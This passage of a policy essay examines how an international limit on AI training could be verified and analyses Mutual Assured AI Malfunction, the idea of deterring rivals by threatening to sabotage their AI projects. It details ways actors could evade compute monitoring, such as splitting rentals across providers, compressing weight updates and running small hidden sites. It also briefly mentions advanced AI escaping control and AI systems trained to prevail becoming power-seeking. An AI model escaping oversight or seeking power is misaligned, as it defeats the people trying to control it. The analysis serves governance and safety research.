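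These methods would have to locate chips more precisely under a treaty than under export controls. An American official enforcing export controls mainly wants to know that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China. Under a treaty, the chip may be in China legally, and inspectors would need to know whether it is in a declared building. A chip at a secret site across town can reach an embassy within a day and can answer a distant server as fast as a chip in the declared building can. To tell the two buildings apart, inspectors would need to put a timing server very close to the declared chips or visit the site.

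### Who uses them

Chip owners often rent their chips to others. Before selling or renting out chips, a company can ask who owns the customer and what the customer does, then check the answers against company registers and sanctions lists. Software can search for hidden owners, but only in the records it has. These checks are useful against smugglers but would do less to enforce a treaty, because a government that meant to cheat could give its secret project a respectable company and genuine papers as cover.

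Audits of cloud providers come closer to what a treaty needs, because they measure how much computing each customer has done. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed used, and by the number of seconds they ran. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 30 days. The total is about 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), the level above which the MIRI draft bans training.

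The customer could hide this by renting 250 chips from each of four companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Even then, providers could not tell from the total what the computing was for, because a drug company screening molecules could use as much as a laboratory training a forbidden model.

### What the chips are doing

If a treaty lets companies serve existing models but limits training, inspectors have to distinguish the two. Power meters can provide initial evidence while revealing little confidential information. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy without a break, whereas customer demand rises and falls during the day. But a company can fill the quiet hours with other work. Post-training makes the distinction harder still, because a model attempting practice tasks uses the chips in the same way as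 one serving customers. A developer could run those attempts in a declared data centre and adjust the weights somewhere else.

Network traffic is more revealing. During training, racks of chips repeatedly send one another corrections to the model's weights, while serving customers mostly involves sending text, which takes very little data. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections is about a terabyte. If inspectors capped each rack's connection at 10 megabytes per second, sending one set would take about 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

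Developers can compress the corrections and send them less often. With the compression used to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, a rough calculation suggests that the cap would slow the larger model's training only about tenfold. Nobody has shown that such compression works across thousands of racks. The cap would also interfere with legitimate services that handle video.

#### Running the work again

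The most ambitious method checks the work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a way to do this without showing inspectors most of the data. It has four main steps:

1. Inspectors attach a tap, a device that copies passing data, to the cables that carry information in and out of a group of chips.
2. The tap turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors get the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
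3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company must feed the matching data into an isolated computer.
4. That computer runs the approved model again on the same questions. If an answer does not match, the chips may have been doing something else.

The method could expose training because training changes the model, so the model's answers would stop matching those of the approved version. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If inspectors rerun 1% of the records, they have a 95% chance of catching a company that has slipped in 300 false ones. Chips can produce different results from the same work, so an honest company might fail the test unless it runs software that keeps the order of calculations fixed.

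A rack might also build up hidden results in its memory and send them out slowly. Inspectors could require the company to wipe the memory regularly and prove that it had. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, estimates from hardware tests that this would take about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's newer systems, because its disks are slow to overwrite. Without disks it might take 43 minutes. A company could tolerate a 43-minute wipe, but could hardly accept a 24-hour one unless wipes were rare.

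#### How far the equipment has got

The AI Futures Project thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, a low price for something that could support a treaty between great powers. But according to Friedman, the project admits that many of the systems the plan needs have not been built, and that central tasks, such as preparing for physical inspections and large-scale monitoring, are off track or have not begun. *Fides*, an open-source software trial of one part of the design, cites a count by the hardware firm Amodo Design that found only four of 17 engineering jobs under way.

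Network taps seem closest to being ready for use. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says engineers could fit them to existing data centres. Engineers still have to find out whether splitting the light in a fibre leaves a strong enough signal, and whether factories can make enough taps in time. Equipment that would restrict existing data centres to serving models is also unfinished, according to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

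Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort and install special hardware. The longer estimate seems more plausible, because testers would have to attack each device repeatedly before a government relied on it for its security. Plan A allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement, which looks optimistic.

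Governments could start work on verification without a treaty. IFP recommends that the United States build one fully verifiable data centre and set up research programmes on verification. If Chinese engineers could then try to fool the equipment, both governments would learn more than from further papers.

### Covert compute

Inspecting only what a country declares has failed before. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. It now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. The equivalent problem for AI is covert compute, meaning chips that a party to an agreement has hidden from the others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to detect covert compute to fail before other parts of verification do.

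The next table combines their description of such sites with the MIRI draft's assumption that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach its 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The times assume that a larger cluster works as efficiently as a small one.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A very large cooling and power system | 3 hours |
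| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

Satellites are good at finding larger data centres if nobody disguises them. In one test, software that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A building for 10,000 H100 chips covers only about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower is unusual on a building that small. Either country can take satellite pictures without the other's permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says they are valuable because they do not depend on what companies publish.

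Electricity records are less helpful for finding hidden data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. A hidden site that uses only 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of ordinary businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Defectors and spies might reveal what satellites miss. The estimate that sites become hard to see below about 10 MW rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Their abilities are secret, so it is hard to know how much a rival should fear detection.

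The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very hard to enforce, because a few containers of chips could cross it in weeks and satellites would probably miss them. Scher and colleagues rely on chip tracking to prevent anyone from filling such containers, but this works only for recorded chips. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it. The higher limit is much easier to check, but it also allows far more capable models.

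#### Whether a small secret project could win

A hidden project could break the rules without gaining much. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute. If the same ratio held for another tenfold cut, a project with 1% of the compute would need nine years to make progress that would otherwise take three months. At the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for the slowdown, it would need about three years. Alexander reports an estimate of more than a decade for a project with the hidden 1.5% of compute.

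These estimates assume that the secret project does most of its own work. A project that stole a finished model from a declared data centre would start much further ahead. A secret project could also use published research, and Plan A would require companies to publish a great deal. The AI Futures Project says it is still substantially uncertain about covert projects, and that members of its team had different intuitions while writing the plan.

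Every limit becomes harder to enforce as AI development needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given job keeps falling to a third of the previous year's level, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years, and a site that satellites can now find would shrink to little more than a shipping container. Better chips would shrink it further, and eventually a university's equipment might be enough. Alexander accepts that deals of this kind would then become impossible. MIRI wants to restrict research to delay this, but secret research would be even harder for inspectors to detect than secret chips.

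### What inspections give away

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see things worth stealing. On a visit, they learn how many chips a company has and how it arranges them. Rerunning the company's computations requires access to the model, the software and perhaps customers' conversations. American companies would suspect Chinese inspectors of spying, particularly after the dispute over distillation, and Chinese companies have as much reason to suspect American inspectors.

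Engineers can reduce this danger by isolating the computer that reruns the work and limiting how much data can leave it. At a limit of one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak out. A ten-page description of a new training method would take about four minutes. The design protects the model much better than the ideas behind it, and a good idea may be worth more than the model to a rival that already has one of its own.

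Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually solve this. They prove mathematically that a computer did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. For AI models, they still require an extremely large amount of computation. In one informal test on small models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Checking only a tiny random sample would make the workload more manageable, though proofs for long conversations require more computation.

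Military sites are harder to check because neither government will want foreign equipment in data centres used for intelligence or military planning. If a treaty exempts these sites, each side can move forbidden work into them, but the armed forces will oppose a treaty that covers them. The governments might agree to inspect only the power supply and the number of chips, though the data centres that raise the most suspicion would then have the weakest checks.

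### What checks on chips cannot reach

Inspectors cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Counting new chips does not reveal what someone asks a private copy of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, or whether they have removed its safeguards. Further training of such models is also hard to police. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of it, but sixteen H100s, which anyone may own without supervision, could exceed that limit in about ten weeks.

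Checks on AI chips also miss work that people do on ordinary computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips and general-purpose processors out of their analysis and say further research is needed to establish whether these could be used to break an agreement. Many small clusters connected over the internet might also be able to do work that inspectors have prevented a single large cluster from doing.

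Weapons are another gap in verification. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive areas such as the military. Verification can therefore support a limit on training the most capable models much better than a promise about how anyone uses existing models.

### How much trust remains

Alexander describes Plan A's agreement as "trustless", meaning that each country would gain from it even if it expected the other to cheat whenever possible. That is partly right, because with hashes and random checks, a company cannot quietly rewrite its records once it learns which of them an inspector wants to see. Under the MIRI working paper's proposal, each country would also rely on a few simple devices of its own and cross-check the results, which avoids relying on chips that both countries have to trust.

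Existing chips do not offer this. If a chip proved its identity with a key built in by Nvidia, it would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted Nvidia and the American government not to have kept a copy of the key. Washington would have the same concern about a chip from Huawei.

Friedman lists what the two countries would still have to trust, including the first declaration of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the people who decide what counts as evidence. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Good engineering can make the hardware more trustworthy, but it cannot prove that the first declaration was complete or that every data cable has a monitoring tap.

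The near-term methods require even more trust. Avellar and Grunewald admit that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents or pictures supplied by the exporter or the owner of the chips, who could fake them. They propose using several methods together. If each of three independent checks misses half of all cheating, the three together miss one case in eight. But the checks are not independent if the same government controls the register, the building and the staff who take the pictures.

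The MIRI paper's title uses the phrase "low trust", which is more accurate than "trustless". A government can accept a limit without being certain of compliance, but it needs enough confidence that it would discover a dangerous violation in time to respond. That depends on speed as well as accuracy, so a sample that exposes cheating within a week is far more useful than a thorough inspection a year later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, restraint at intermediate levels of risk lasts only if each side sees the other's progress soon enough.

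Both countries would also have to agree on what the evidence means. Suppose inspectors rerun work from a Chinese data centre and 0.5% of the answers do not match. Chinese engineers blame a software update, and the Americans suspect hidden training. More measurements may narrow the disagreement, but somebody still has to make a decision, and the MIRI draft leaves that to a council in which the accused country has a veto.

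## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that suspects its rival of building superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the project, even without a treaty or a vote on an inspection council. If each government can do this to the other, and both know it, they may hold back without an agreement.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project if it learns that the rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger, and the great power could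 lose everything either way. A rival that foresees the sabotage has much less reason to start such a project.

The paper predicts that great powers will behave like this by default, and it recommends that they make the standoff more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists some ways to do so. Governments would tell each other which projects alarm them, start with mild measures and escalate gradually, avoid fortifying their data centres, and let rivals check what goes on inside them.

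The threat works only if four things are true of each side:

- It can see its rival's project early enough to act.
- It can disable the project, or at least set it back a long way.
- Its rival knows roughly what would provoke it.
- Both expect the response to stay limited.

A government with poor intelligence may attack a harmless data centre or overlook a dangerous one. If it cannot do much damage, its rival will ignore the threat. If it is unclear what would provoke sabotage, a company may do so by accident. A government that expects sabotage to lead to war may be afraid to attempt it, or may decide to start the war itself.

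### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker expects devastating retaliation. Tan shows how the prospect of retaliation deters a first strike. Let V be what a country would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, I the cost of the strike, D the damage from a nuclear war, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire. The strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

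With the figures from Tan's AI race (a cost of 1, a loss of 20 and an 80% chance of success), the prize again has to exceed 6.25. At a 10% chance, it has to exceed 190. Missiles hidden in submarines push the chance of success towards zero, so no realistic prize is big enough. Tan thinks the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate like this, because the winner would dominate it completely. A country that fears losing therefore has to act before the race ends, as MAIM proposes.

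The next table draws mainly on a comparison by Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To retaliate after an attack | To disable a project before it succeeds |
| Trigger | Missiles in flight | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect a launch | Much of the progress is in software |
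| Finding out who attacked | Usually easy | Often hard |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Risk of losing control | A warhead cannot launch itself | An advanced AI system might escape |
| Shared understanding | Decades of practice | Very little so far |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years |

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a developer that expects its project to fail has a reason not to begin, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. That is a fair answer about attribution, but prevention makes good information more important. A state that relies on prevention has to judge its rival's laboratories correctly for years, while a nuclear power can know little about them and still be fairly safe, because it only has to notice an attack.

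In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Nuclear peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides must be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a parallel with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. The parallel works as long as data centres resemble cities, which a country fears losing but does not fight with. It weakens as armed forces start to run their cyber operations from the same data centres, because a first strike would then also partly disarm the other side.

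### A line that companies could drift across

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. They consider it the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become overwhelming. The risk of losing control of it would worry even a country's allies.

AI progress may never offer such a clear moment. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so a laboratory can approach the threshold without running a separate project that spies could find. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), coding agents had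 become so important in AI engineering by October 2026 that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle had arguably begun. A foreign intelligence agency would have to work out whether a laboratory's staff were still directing the agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But someone has to decide to attack a power grid, whereas a company could start a recursion without deciding to, by giving its agents one more task each month.

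Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks a line drawn that late leaves too little margin for error. He would draw it earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which are much easier to see. That would solve much of the monitoring problem, but it would also put ordinary commercial AI under threat of attack.

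### Seeing the project and stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier developers need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A rival can therefore find the building but may misjudge the work inside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials ordering sabotage because they see China stockpiling chips, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for roughly that reason.

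Better spying would help, but an agent who learns how far a laboratory has got may also learn how to copy its methods. The laboratory's government has no good way to tell whether the agent came to monitor progress or to steal the methods.

Sabotage would also probably only delay an AI project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis observed, players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. He admits this is a small sample.

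If the prize is large enough, a country will accept a high chance of failure. If superintelligence is worth 100 times what a project costs, the project is a good bet unless sabotage has more than a 99% chance of stopping it for good. In a close race, though, the threat of a delay may be enough to deter a country. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage sets it back six, its rival overtakes it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat has some value even against a government that races anyway, because guarding against sabotage takes resources away from research, and the government may choose less provocative methods.

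### How threatening each side looks to the other

For the threat to keep the peace, each government must also know when it is frightening the other. Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, doubts that Washington is good at recognising this. He suspects that China finds American chip controls more threatening than American officials realise, and the three people who proposed MAIM all support those controls.

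Wright's example is Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the best chips that TSMC makes there, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt China as well as the United States. US export controls removed much of that deterrent. Under MAIM's logic, a China that was falling behind might even want the factories disabled. Washington has since licensed some better chips, but Beijing has let few of them in, so his argument still largely applies.

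Sabotage could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation, and if American leaders think so, they will ignore China's threat of sabotage. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The proposed ladder of small steps is meant to limit escalation, since a mild first measure gives both sides time to negotiate. But both would have to recognise the first step as a warning and not the start of a war.

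Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make governments nervous under any policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, and cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They add that the standoff could get worse as laboratories become harder to hack, because a government that wants to stop a rival may then have only missiles left to threaten with.

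### How long it could last

Deterrence is probably temporary, because the large data centres that make easy targets will matter less as AI development needs less compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect the threat to slow AI progress for a while but not to halt it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and want it to hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

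Those years would be useful if researchers spent them making AI safer. But a long standoff might also do harm, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Governments would want AI systems that are good at prevailing over an adversary, and training for that might encourage the systems to seek power. Governments would probably want such systems even without a standoff, so the extra harm is uncertain.

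### Whether either government thinks this way

Neither government has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that American officials assumed the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Most reports he had seen suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

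This evidence is limited because a government preparing covert sabotage would not announce it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber forces. A government could therefore have the means to carry out the threat without a doctrine for using them.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are his judgement, and the first depends on the American lead growing well beyond the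 few months of late 2026. While the gap is that small, China can try to close it by distillation or theft, at much less risk than an attack.

Past cases also give reason to doubt the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much.

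American proposals in 2026 mostly aim to protect AI projects from attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit to sanctions and other penalties for theft or sabotage of American AI, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis. Mazarr would add a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects. Such reassurance may matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could be tempted into preventive conflict if they thought the United States would use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states.

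Mazarr would disperse, conceal and harden data centres, while Hendrycks would leave them visible and exposed. Mazarr's advice makes sense if the advantages of AI arrive gradually, so that no single moment decides the contest. If they arrive suddenly, his measures would leave a rival with little hope of stopping the leader's project. Concealment would also make it harder for either side to check whether the other is keeping to an agreement.

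Chinese researchers have written more about accidents than about deterrence. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may mistake a technical malfunction for a deliberate attack. She recommends confidence-building measures and better communication about incidents. This risk complicates MAIM, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage would be quick to suspect it.

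### Joining deterrence to an agreement

An agreement could provide much of the information and clarity that the threat of sabotage lacks. If the two governments declared their chips and let each other check how companies use them, each would be less likely to mistake a cloud service for a secret project. A written limit on training would also make it clearer to both what would provoke sabotage. The threat, in turn, would mean that violating the agreement had consequences. Scher and colleagues describe the possible use of force against violators as a "deterrence regime" at the core of their draft treaty, and they spell it out partly to prevent misuse.

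Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to come first and to lead governments to accept inspections that show their projects are harmless. Inspections would then gradually replace spying. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten a project it cannot see, and under this plan it could see the project only by threatening it. The two sides could avoid this problem by starting with information they can share with little risk, such as the location and size of data centres that satellites can already find.

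More detailed information is harder to share because a government could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Covert sabotage would also damage the incident channel, because if Washington had a known policy of disabling dangerous Chinese projects, Beijing would have little reason to believe a call explaining that a break-in was an accident. The governments could reduce this problem by promising not to sabotage each other secretly and by giving an accused country a fixed time to explain itself before anyone acts. A company's records of what its chips were doing could then settle a complaint under the agreement or give the other government grounds to call off an attack.
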